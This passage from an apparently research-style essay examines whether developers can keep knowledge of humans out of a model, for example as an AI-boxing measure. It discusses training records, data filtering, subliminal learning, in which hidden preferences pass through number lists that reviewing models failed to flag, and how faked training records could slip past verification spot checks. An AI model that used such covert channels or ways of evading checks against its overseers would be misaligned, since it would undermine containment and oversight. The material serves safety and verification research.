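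In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the behaviour of rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The three rules were about equally simple. The models mastered one almost at once, made no progress on another, and kept learning from the third for as long as training continued. Data with a short description can therefore give a model a great deal to learn. This is consistent with the inequality, because what the models learned was the same in every world and so was not part of H. The minimax theorem and other generic knowledge are not part of H for the same reason.

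Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained models on data containing almost no contingent facts. They started two small networks from random weights. One generated short computer programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The first was rewarded when its programs helped the second keep learning in the direction it was already moving. The first network soon produced programs for the Fibonacci numbers and other well-known sequences. Neither network trained on any natural data, but the second became steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and DNA as the researchers used more computing power.

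Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating contingent information from structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. In their account, self-play supplies only the shared structure, so the facts a model lacks set a lower limit on its error on English. The inequality is a precise version of their claim that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

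Their model could also infer a rule from examples in its context. When shown sums of pairs of numbers, it began to predict the lower four binary digits of the answer correctly after about four examples, and the upper four by the eighth. It had fewer than 25 million weights, so larger models might behave differently. But a model whose training record contains almost nothing about humans can evidently still draw inferences when someone supplies the evidence.

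The bound also doesn't cover readiness to learn. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that a model learns faster from real-world data if it is first trained on the output of random computations, before anyone has chosen a task. Such an advantage may be small in practice. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave models extra training on artificial data, including the kind of bracket language that Hu and colleagues had used, before training them on English. This helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of English followed, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens once the researchers had also tuned how they set the starting weights. Some of the gains reported earlier may therefore reflect poorly chosen starting weights in the comparison models.

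### Information from the tester

A tester's prompts and tools can supply information that is missing from the training record, as the biology passages did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The tester can account for the information in such a passage. But a prompt that reveals nothing on its own may reveal something when combined with the model's weights.

Tulsiani gives an example with three binary digits. X and Y are independent coin tosses, and Z is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Y alone carries 0 bits about X, and so does Z alone, but together they determine X completely. Suppose that X is some fact about humans, that a random digit Y happens to be in the weights, and that the tester's prompt contains Z. The model can now work out X, although neither its weights nor the prompt carried any information about it. If Q stands for everything the tester supplies, including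 access to tools, the safe version of the bound is

I(H; answer) ≤ I(H; D, A, S, Q).

A prover can gain new information from people's questions or from web searches, however clean its training was. This can't happen if it receives only randomly generated formulas.

### Why the figure is never quite zero

Real training data always carry some information about the people who prepared them. Kumar and Garrabrant observe in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned them to resemble problems people care about. A collection of theorems has the same weakness, since someone decided which theorems were worth including.

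The format of numbers can also be informative. In a 2022 discussion of the subject, one participant listed details of the standard way computers store fractions, such as how many digits it allows and how it handles numbers extremely close to zero, and estimated that each detail carries a few bits of information. Another replied that many of these choices are natural, and guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would treat tiny numbers the same way. On that guess, this one detail carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which could rule out up to nine-tenths of the possible builders.

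Design choices can carry information even when the training data do not. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones made their models better at predicting web text and DNA, which they acknowledge let in a limited amount of information about natural data. The number of options sets an upper limit on that amount. Picking one of 1,000 combinations of settings, for example, can convey at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is far too little to store an anatomy textbook, but more than the 4 bits needed to identify one builder among sixteen.

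### Dalrymple's octopus test

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, proposed an informal version of the zero-bit condition in *Side-channels*, a short post from December 2022. Under his proposal, developers should use only training inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model. That model, which physicists have since replaced, describes electrons as moving in fixed orbits. Inputs that pass this test can't teach a model about human psychology, virology or biochemistry, because they would be just as likely in a world where all three were different.

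The octopuses are only an example, and a developer who compared the actual world with theirs alone could miss information in the inputs. If octopuses also counted in base ten, base-ten numerals would pass the test but still rule out many other kinds of builder. The inputs carry zero information only if they are equally likely in every world on the list.

Dalrymple added the condition that the training program should have no access to a clock, a network or a source of randomness, and should run on memory that corrects its own errors. A fixed calculation, carried out correctly, gives the same result wherever anyone runs it, so the result can't depend on facts about the surroundings. The condition is meant to ensure that H has no route to W outside the record. Memory faults are an exception. Dalrymple cited rates of between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and put the training of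 GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, at one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the whole run would have no more than about 0.06 faults, and any fault would be close to random.

*AI Neorealism*, another post by Dalrymple from the same month, explains why such a guarantee is attractive. It describes a nearly worst-case way of thinking about AI that does not rely on the observed behaviour of current networks, because that behaviour might change as networks grow. Even on this view, Dalrymple left open the possibility of hiding concrete facts about the world from an arbitrarily powerful model.

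The best example in *Side-channels* is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. Strictly speaking, even this fails the test, because humans invented Go and settled on a 19-by-19 board, and octopus minds might have done neither. Dalrymple's other example is a simulation of randomly shaped objects that obey Newton's laws, which would be more useful to engineers but riskier. The large collections of web text and video that most developers use are much further from passing, and Dalrymple did not expect either condition to be met by default.

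### Could such a model be useful?

Two weeks later, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* quoted Dalrymple's test and claimed that developers could satisfy both conditions "with no performance penalty". Dalrymple had said only that making the computation repeatable need not slow training noticeably. *Side-channels* describes a real trade-off in the choice of data.

A commenter objected that almost no useful task passes the test. The post's author had suggested that a model might safely learn about technology and perhaps the human economy. The commenter replied that the chemical industry would be different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and the clothing industry would be different if its customers lived underwater. Even designing a faster processor requires detailed knowledge of existing factories, tools and software, and a description of what the customer wants. The commenter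 thought that at most a few very narrow parts of this work, such as some optimisation problems, would be the same in a universe with different physics. The author conceded that this might be a serious problem but still wanted experiments to find out how much a restricted model could do.

Stern and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence on the narrower question of whether human-free data can replace human text. They gave each model a fixed amount of computing power and varied how much of it was used on artificial data before training on English. No model trained partly on artificial data modelled English better than one trained only on English. Even when they limited the English to 100 million tokens, repeating that text worked better than using any of the artificial data. This supports the commenter's view for a system that has to work with language, but it has little bearing on a theorem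 prover, whose success depends on finding proofs rather than predicting what people write.

Theorem proving is still the most promising exception. The system that Poesia and colleagues built from bare axioms comes close to passing, since many kinds of minds could plausibly arrive at the same logic and arithmetic. NanoProof does not pass, because its list of tokens comes from a model of English. The information bound is still valid despite the commenter's objection, but the objection suggests that the bound will be harder to keep low for systems that are more useful to people.

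### The premises the argument needs

The input-side argument can now replace its loose premise about what a model's making "carried" with conditions that someone could check or dispute:

1. *A complete record.* Facts about humans could affect the finished weights only through the data, design choices and starting weights in the record.
2. *No informative traces.* The data would have been just as probable whichever kind of builder had made the model.
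3. *No informative design.* The same is true of the design choices and starting weights, even to someone who has already seen the data.
4. *A target that cannot be derived.* The facts in question differ between possible worlds, and do not follow from mathematics or from anything else that is true in all of those worlds.

If all four hold, the finished weights contain no information about those facts.

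The coin-toss example is the reason for the last clause of the third premise. The data might include an encrypted description of humans, and the code might include the key. Each could look like random digits to an auditor who examined it without the other, but a model trained with both could learn a great deal about humans.

Small errors in the premises have different consequences. If the data and design together carry 5 bits about humans, the developer can still claim that the weights carry at most 5 bits, which may be few enough for some purposes. If the record is incomplete, the developer can't claim any limit, because a single unrecorded file could contain any amount of information about people.

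## Can anyone know everything that went into a model?

The information bound holds only if the training record is complete, which is hard to achieve even for developers who make it their main goal. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-weight language model meant to contain no knowledge from after 1930. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1930 cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. Researchers can use such a model to study how well it predicts later events or learns skills that did not yet exist, such as programming.

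Any later text in the training data would spoil these experiments. *Leakage* is excluded material that enters training despite the controls, and Levine and colleagues call preventing it their most important objective. They built a classifier and used it to filter the training text. It looks for anachronisms using *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. A phrase like "Second World War" is common in modern text and almost absent from text written before 1931, so a document with several such phrases is probably modern.

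### What talkie knew anyway

The filter did not catch everything. An early version of talkie with 7 billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. When a user asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Roosevelt and listed three of the laws he signed. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. A well-informed reader in 1930 would have heard of Roosevelt, then governor of New York, but could not have named laws that nobody had yet written. The version with 13 billion weights had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

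This leak became obvious only through conversations with the finished model. A single correct answer about the New Deal was enough to show that the training data included later text.

Levine and colleagues describe several ways modern text can enter a collection of old documents. Some modern documents have the wrong date in their catalogue entries. Some old works include introductions or footnotes that an editor added decades later, so a novel from 1850 may come with an essay from 1960. Either kind of document can look old to anyone who checks only the title and date.

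Transcription can also introduce modern knowledge. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text had to come from scans of printed pages. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on the output of conventional scan-reading software achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, because the software makes so many mistakes. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Systems based on modern AI models read the pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. The team is therefore building its own transcription system from historical material.

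Modern models also influenced talkie after its main training. To make it conversational, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and other old reference works. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's responses, and trained talkie to produce the kind that Claude rated highly. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered articles common on modern websites. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and hope to use a historical model as the judge in future.

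On the same page, they describe historical models as "contamination-free by construction". In AI research, *contamination* usually means that test questions were in the training data. The phrase is reasonable in that sense, because a few stray documents about the United Nations are unlikely to include the answers to a programming test. But it would be wrong as a claim about knowledge of the modern world in general, because talkie's ignorance depended on a filter that let some of that knowledge through.

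When talkie came out, outsiders could not search its training data for the stray documents. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that anyone could download the model's weights and hoped that its developers would later release the training data. Levine and colleagues were working on better ways to detect leaks and planned to release a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They do not appear to have released that model by early December.

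Keeping out text from after 1930 is easier than keeping out text about humans. Most documents have a date, though it is sometimes wrong, and large collections of text from before the cutoff exist. No catalogue records whether a document contains information about people, and nearly every document in talkie's collection contains some.

### How much a filter leaves behind

*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the unwanted material that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed material that was unwanted. A filter can achieve perfect recall by removing everything, but its precision would then be very low.

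Suppose 1% of a trillion training tokens, or 10 billion, concern humans. A filter with 98% recall removes 9.8 billion of them and leaves 200 million, roughly the length of 1,500 books. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* got better at answering biology questions after fine-tuning on at most 305 million tokens of withheld papers, so 200 million is not a trivial amount, even though text scattered through a long training run may teach a model less than the same text presented all at once.

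A recall of 98% is achievable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had that recall, but only 44% precision. At that precision, the filter in the example would remove 9.8 / 0.44, or about 22 billion tokens, of which more than 12 billion would have nothing to do with humans. A developer with a trillion tokens could tolerate that loss.

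The 1% figure is optimistic, though. It might suit a collection of mathematics and code, but if half of the text concerned humans, which is more likely for web pages, a filter with the same recall would leave 10 billion tokens about humans.

A developer who wanted to leave only a million of the original 10 billion tokens would need a recall of 99.99%. If a filter catches all n unwanted documents in a test, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 documents. People would also have to identify those documents correctly. If they overlook the same subtle references to humans as the filter does, the measured recall will be too high.

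Shilov and colleagues add that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, as with the modern footnotes in talkie's old books. They also cite evidence that a small absolute amount of malicious text can influence even a large model trained on far more data. If so, a developer can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute what the filter missed.

### Confining what the filter misses

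Shilov and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage from missed documents. They train on the unwanted text rather than removing it, but try to confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which they then delete. They call the method *selective gradient masking*, after the gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights.

The developers reserve a small set of weights for the unwanted subject and use a classifier to sort the training text into three groups. Text that is clearly about the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights. For text that is clearly about something else, the developers switch off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text that the classifier could not place confidently can change all the weights. At the end of training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

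The method helps with labelling mistakes because a missed document tends to change the weights that already handle its subject. If the reserved weights hold most of the network's knowledge of biology, a stray biology article among the uncertain documents will mainly change those weights, and deleting them at the end will remove most of the article's effect. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how much unlabelled documents changed each part of the network.

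In their first test, they trained a model with 64 million weights on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove its Spanish while deliberately leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model learned a noticeable amount of Spanish from even a few missed stories. With selective masking, its Spanish improved much more slowly as the number of missed stories grew, although its English was slightly worse. In larger models, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network, but the largest model in this comparison was still tiny by current standards.

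The researchers then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, using a real classifier that made mistakes. For any given level of performance on other subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did. Masking needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. To measure how readily the models could learn biology, the researchers fine-tuned them on it until they matched an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens after masking and also after the strictest filter, which had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. It took 85 million after a filter that removed only biology, and 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

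Selective masking leaves a model nearly as ignorant as a well-filtered one, but the model has still trained on the unwanted text. The information bound is therefore no longer close to zero and can't support the claim that the model lacks the knowledge. Instead, the developer has to use tests such as fine-tuning to show that the deletion removed it. The method would also be awkward for removing knowledge of humans, because most of what a model learns from ordinary text might have to go into the part marked for deletion.

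### When another model wrote the data

Filtering and masking both depend on a person or program recognising unwanted material by reading it. Text written by one model can influence another model trained on it in ways that no reader would notice.

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call *subliminal learning*, and published it in 2025 and then in *Nature* in 2026. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, closely followed their design. They told one copy of an ordinary language model, the "teacher", to love a particular animal, such as owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and kept 30,000 replies that contained only whole numbers below 1,000. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on those replies and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student named the teacher's animal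 much more often than it had before training. Llama 3.1, one of the two models they tested, did so almost every time.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code. They had other models examine the data for the hidden preference, but the models failed to detect it. Shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect, so the order of the numbers had carried the information.

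The teacher and student usually have to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the owl preference passed between copies of one model but did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that the two copies start with identical weights, and that learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's output on number prompts. The teacher's output then shifts by Jδ. If the student trains to match it by minimising the squared error, its first step is in the direction JᵀJδ. The agreement between that step and the teacher's own change is

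δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, the student's weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of J, and the same guarantee doesn't apply.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of the particular network. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights before copying it to make the teacher and the student. If the effect depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times in the other.

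The student may also pick up a different preference from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for colours, animals and cities, then measured how training changed the probability of every possible answer. In 75% of 900 cases, another answer, often a related one, gained more probability than the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student more likely to answer green. A tester who checked only for emerald might have missed the change.

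### Can knowledge pass the same way?

Most of these experiments involve preferences, such as a fondness for owls, rather than knowledge, and a one-line instruction could produce those preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could acquire knowledge it had no other way of getting. They created a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turned any four numbers into four others. Its behaviour was a contingent fact that nobody could derive from mathematics or find in a book.

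Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of this network's inputs and outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions. They removed everything that contained digits or words related to the task, and trained a student on the rest. On new inputs, the student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best simple linear formula, fitted directly to the examples, reached 27%. The student therefore picked up part of the network's behaviour from text that never mentioned it.

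This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each point. When it trained only on the teacher's text, it learned to answer with four numbers but could not predict them. The effect was also weaker for two other random networks. But text alone was enough to improve an ability the student already had. Training a student on answers to unrelated questions from a model that was good at counting letters raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when training changed only part of the network.

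A model's probabilities contain much more information than its final answer. A *soft label* is a full set of probabilities, such as 70% cat, 20% fox and 10% dog, where an ordinary label would just be "cat". In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) studied what soft labels can reveal about facts that a teacher model has memorised. They trained teachers on inputs paired with random labels, which a teacher could learn only by memorising. They then trained student models on the teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested them on the others. The students often did better than chance on pairings they had never seen, and in some cases got all of them right. With enough soft labels, a student could reconstruct the teacher's responses to every possible input, including the memorised ones.

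None of these experiments tested whether a student could pick up facts about people. But a general-purpose model has memorised many such facts, and a student that starts from related weights and trains on that model's output probabilities could plausibly acquire some of them, even if all the training text were about algebra. A prover that starts from its own random weights and trains only on finished text is much less exposed to this effect.

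AlphaProof is somewhere between these cases. Gemini, which knows a great deal about people, wrote AlphaProof's 80 million formal problems. If the two models' starting weights were unconnected, subliminal learning of the kind found so far should be weak or absent. Gemini could still have left more ordinary traces in the problems, such as its choice of variable names. The listicles show that a modern model can influence an unrelated one through ratings alone.

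### Looking for the responsible data

If reading the data does not reveal the problem, a developer might try to calculate which examples caused it. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, usually by checking whether learning from that example pushes the weights in the same direction as learning the behaviour would. It does not depend on the example's meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

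The results were inconsistent. The best method worked well for one Qwen model with a hidden preference for dogs. The top-ranked 30% of the number lists produced the whole effect, and training on only the lowest-ranked lists made the model less likely to name dogs than it was originally. The same method worked much less well on the same model for elephants. When the researchers ranked whole lists rather than individual numbers, all three methods did almost nothing for a model called OLMo, except in the case of dogs. The researchers could not explain the differences.

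A rival method usually did better. Teachers with different favourite animals produce nearly identical lists, and ignoring the few numbers on which they differ removes most of the effect. But this requires comparison teachers with other preferences, which a developer facing an unknown influence would not have. Attribution has a similar weakness, because the researchers had to specify the behaviour in advance and use a model that already showed it. Both methods might help trace a known leak, but neither could prove that a dataset contains nothing about people.

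Even data that no model wrote can change a model's behaviour if someone chooses which parts to train on. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with lists of truly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards or away from a chosen animal, then trained a fresh copy while ignoring some of the numbers that pushed the wrong way. This changed the animal that the model named as its favourite. The results are preliminary, and the numbers that worked best varied between models.

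The information about animals was in the choice of which random numbers to ignore, not in the numbers themselves. A complete training record therefore has to describe how developers selected the data as well as the data itself. If a model wrote, rated or selected any of the data, the record has to cover that model too, along with any earlier model that did the same for it. This tracing can safely stop only at models that started from random weights and clean data. For talkie, it leads to Claude, which has extensive knowledge of the modern world.

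### Proving that a record is true

So far we have assumed that the developer is honest and that any errors in the record are mistakes. A regulator or a rival company might not want to rely on that honesty, because a developer could train on anything and then publish a record that omits whatever it wants to hide.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives the standard formulation of this problem. It defines a *proof-of-training-data* as a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that a model's weights came from training on particular data. With high probability, honest developers should pass and dishonest ones should fail, even if they use as much computing power as they realistically can.

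The obvious method is for the verifier to repeat the whole training run, but this would cost as much as the original. Small differences between processors also mean that two runs of the same training rarely end with exactly the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore ask the developer to hand over the data, the code and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then makes several cheaper checks:

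- *Repeating short stretches.* The verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and sees whether the result is close to the reported one.
- *Looking for fresh memories.* A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades. If the developer really used a batch of data at a certain point, the next checkpoint should show the advantage.
- *Fixing the random choices.* A formula derives the starting weights and the order of the data from the data themselves. Changing even one document changes both completely, which makes it very hard to invent a second set of data that would lead to the same weights.

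The new tests added about 1.3% to the cost of training. In experiments on models with up to about a billion weights, the checks caught the known ways of faking a record, such as joining the beginning of one run to the end of another.

The checks were weakest at detecting training on extra data left out of the record, the kind of cheating that matters most for a claim that a model lacks knowledge. The memory test can't detect such data because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Repeating a stretch of training would reveal the extra data, but only if the verifier chose the right stretch. Large additions cause a visible jump in the weights, which shows the verifier where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places.

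Their procedure also doesn't cover *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because that data doesn't exist when training begins. NanoProof was trained this way in its final stage, when the network learned from proofs it had found.

Liu and Sharma (2026) offer a stronger system in *Training Witnesses*. Their software runs alongside the training and logs every update to the weights. Each log entry contains *hashes*, short codes calculated from the batch of data and from the state of the model before and after the update. Changing the data or the weights would change the codes. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an early entry without invalidating every later one.

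Calculating a code from every weight at every step would be slow, so the software first combines the weights into a much smaller set of numbers. In theory, a cheat could change the weights without changing these numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change would have to affect many weights at once. This makes the change easier to detect when the software repeats a random sample of the updates, 1% in their main tests, and compares the results.

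The chance of catching a false entry through such spot checks depends on how many there are. If the software repeats each update with a probability of 1%, a developer who falsifies k updates escapes every check with probability

0.99ᵏ.

The chance that every false update goes undetected is about 37% for 100 false updates and less than 1% for 500, but 99% for a single one. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system was almost certain to detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research suggests are needed to plant harmful behaviour in a model. A claim that a model knows nothing about a subject needs a stricter standard. In Choi and colleagues' main experiments, each update used nearly half a million tokens, enough to hold several textbooks. One such update would probably teach a model very little, but the certificate could not rule out that an undeclared one had been used.

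The system is efficient enough to be practical. For a model with 2 billion weights, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Older cryptographic methods, which prove every step, are too slow for models of that size. Liu and Sharma's approach assumes that the verifier knows the starting weights and that the developer cannot tamper with the disguised program that signs the entries. The second is an assumption about engineering, since the developer controls the computer that runs the program.

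A verifier with access to the data can use the finished certificate to check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The check compares codes, and a paraphrase has a different code, so it works only for the exact passage. A verifier can check for a particular paragraph from an anatomy textbook, but there is no code for "anything about humans". To support the claim that the training data contained nothing about humans, someone would still have to examine all the certified data and judge what they reveal.

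A certificate shows which data produced the weights, not whether the data were informative. If talkie's developers had issued one, it could have confirmed that the model trained on their 260 billion tokens, including the stray documents about the United Nations. A certificate for one of the owl experiments would correctly confirm that the student had trained only on numbers, but it would not show whether those numbers conveyed anything else.

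## What can a model infer about humans from data that never mention them?

Training data can reflect the people who produced them even when the training record is complete and truthful. If a filter removes every document that mentions people, the remaining documents may still contain *indirect traces*, which are features that carry information about an excluded subject without mentioning it. For example, a physics exercise that gives a length in feet does not describe anyone's body, but the unit is roughly as long as a human foot.

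Technical data can contain several kinds of trace:

| Trace | Example | What it could disclose about the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Numbers in base ten | That they may have ten fingers, or some other set of ten to count on |
| Units | Lengths in feet, days of 24 hours | Roughly how big they are and how they divide their time |
| Choice of problems | Many calculations about chemistry near 37 °C | The temperature at which something important to them works, perhaps their own bodies |
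| Variable names | A program that calls its inputs "wage" and "age" | Words of their language and things they keep track of |
| Errors | Two neighbouring letters swapped, or a digit lost halfway through a long sum | The layout of their keyboards and the limits of their attention |

Each of these clues has other possible explanations. Base ten would also suit a species with two fingers on each of five arms, and 37 °C might be a good temperature for some industrial process. To learn about humans from a clue, a model has to pick up the pattern and also connect it with the people who caused it. Training is good at picking up patterns, because any pattern that helps to predict the data lowers the error, but connecting a pattern with people is much harder.

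### Human habits in records of chemistry and chess

Chemists' records show strong habits. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals that chemists grow from metal oxides and amines, a class of organic compounds. A public database held 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 different amines, but 70 of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. Unpublished notebooks had a similar pattern. Three students had recorded 557 attempts at one type of reaction over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value used in earlier published work.

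Jia and colleagues tested whether the popular amines worked better by running 548 experiments on 55 amines under randomly chosen conditions. At least one experiment succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. Cost and availability did not explain the preference either, so the chemists' own habits were the remaining explanation.

Those habits affected models trained on the records. A model trained on 467 reactions that people had chosen correctly predicted 69% of new outcomes, while one trained on 370 random reactions predicted 79%. Whenever the two disagreed in this test, the model trained on human choices predicted failure. The trace of human behaviour in that model took the form of mistakes about chemistry.

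A learner with only the database could hardly have done better than Jia and colleagues, who already knew that people had chosen the reactions and still needed hundreds of experiments to separate human habit from chemical fact. Even then, they could not identify the psychological cause. Chemists might favour symmetrical molecules because they find them attractive or easier to remember, and either reason would skew the record in the same way. Such preferences may also be sensible. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes chemists' preference for familiar conditions and purchasable reagents as a rational way to make success likely.

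Chess games are a better test of what a model learns unaided, because a game record is just a list of moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network with 50 million weights, initially random, only to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games that people had played online. Karvonen then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to distinguish players with Elo ratings (a numerical measure of chess skill) below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

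An estimate of skill helps the network because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen changed the estimate and confirmed that the network used it. In games that began with 20 random moves, pushing the internal activity towards "high skill" raised the network's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. In ordinary games, pushing it towards low skill cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

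The network had therefore estimated something about the players from data that never described them. But Karvonen needed the players' ratings to train the probe, and the network had not been given those ratings. It had learned a quantity that rose with the quality of the moves. The same quantity would be useful to a network trained on games between chess programs of varying strength, so its presence does not imply that the network has any concept of a person.

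Chess moves can also identify individual players. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that picked the right player from among thousands with 98% accuracy, given 100 games by the unknown player and 100 by each candidate. Much of the information is in the opening moves, since many players memorise a few openings and repeat them. In a similar test on 400 players, reported in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), accuracy was 98.3% with all the moves from 100 games but only 11% with ten games and no opening moves, which is still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing. Errors were informative too, because a model fitted to one player tended to make that player's kind of blunder.

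These game records carry a good deal of information about people, by the measure used for the information bound, but the systems could only match games to other games. Without the labelled games, they could have grouped the records by player but could not have attached a name, an age or a body to any group.

### A map without place names

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives an unusually pure example of a model that recovers structure without learning what it represents. Park gave each of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants a code such as c_1234. Park then trained a network from random weights to answer seven kinds of geometric question about the coded cities, such as the distance between two of them or the area of a triangle. The training data contained no coordinates or place names. A linear probe could still read the cities' coordinates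 from the network's internal activity, and plotting the main directions of variation in that activity produced a recognisable world map.

The map shows where large numbers of people live, a detailed contingent fact about humans. The network had no way to discover this, because nothing in its data indicated that the points were settlements or that anyone lived in them. If a tester had asked it where people live, it would have failed, and on most definitions of knowledge that failure would have correctly indicated that it didn't know. But one sentence of explanation could have turned the map into knowledge, provided the network could understand the sentence.

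### Connecting a trace with existing knowledge

A model that has already learned about the world can sometimes infer what explains its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether a language model can work out censored information from hints scattered across its training data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five hidden cities, which were labelled with codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, so any single statement revealed little about which city a code stood for. When asked to identify the hidden city, the model named the right one, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. It also chose the right local food 57% of the time when the wrong answers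 came from neighbouring countries.

The model had none of the distance statements in its context when it answered, and the researchers did not let it reason in writing first, so it must have combined the statements during fine-tuning. Statements of the same kind worked less well when the researchers put up to 200 of them in the prompt.

Other tasks used facts that the model could not have encountered before. In one, the researchers trained models on the results of individual tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. From the probabilities that the models gave to the two answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. In another task, GPT-3.5 trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden functions and could then write definitions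 for most of the simple ones, including x + 883. In a harder version, the data came from two unnamed functions. The model did not often identify the pair, but it did so more often than chance would predict.

Treutlein and colleagues stressed that the ability was unreliable, that they had built special datasets to bring it out, and that models of the time were unlikely to use it on anything dangerous. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Both models are several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

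The more lasting limit is that the models already had relevant knowledge. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris from ordinary text, including roughly how far it is from other cities and what people eat there, so the distances only had to identify City 50337 as Paris. The coins' biases were new to the model, but it had already learned what coins and probabilities are and how to state a percentage. These experiments therefore show that a model can connect traces with existing knowledge, but not that a model with no knowledge of cities could have discovered Paris.

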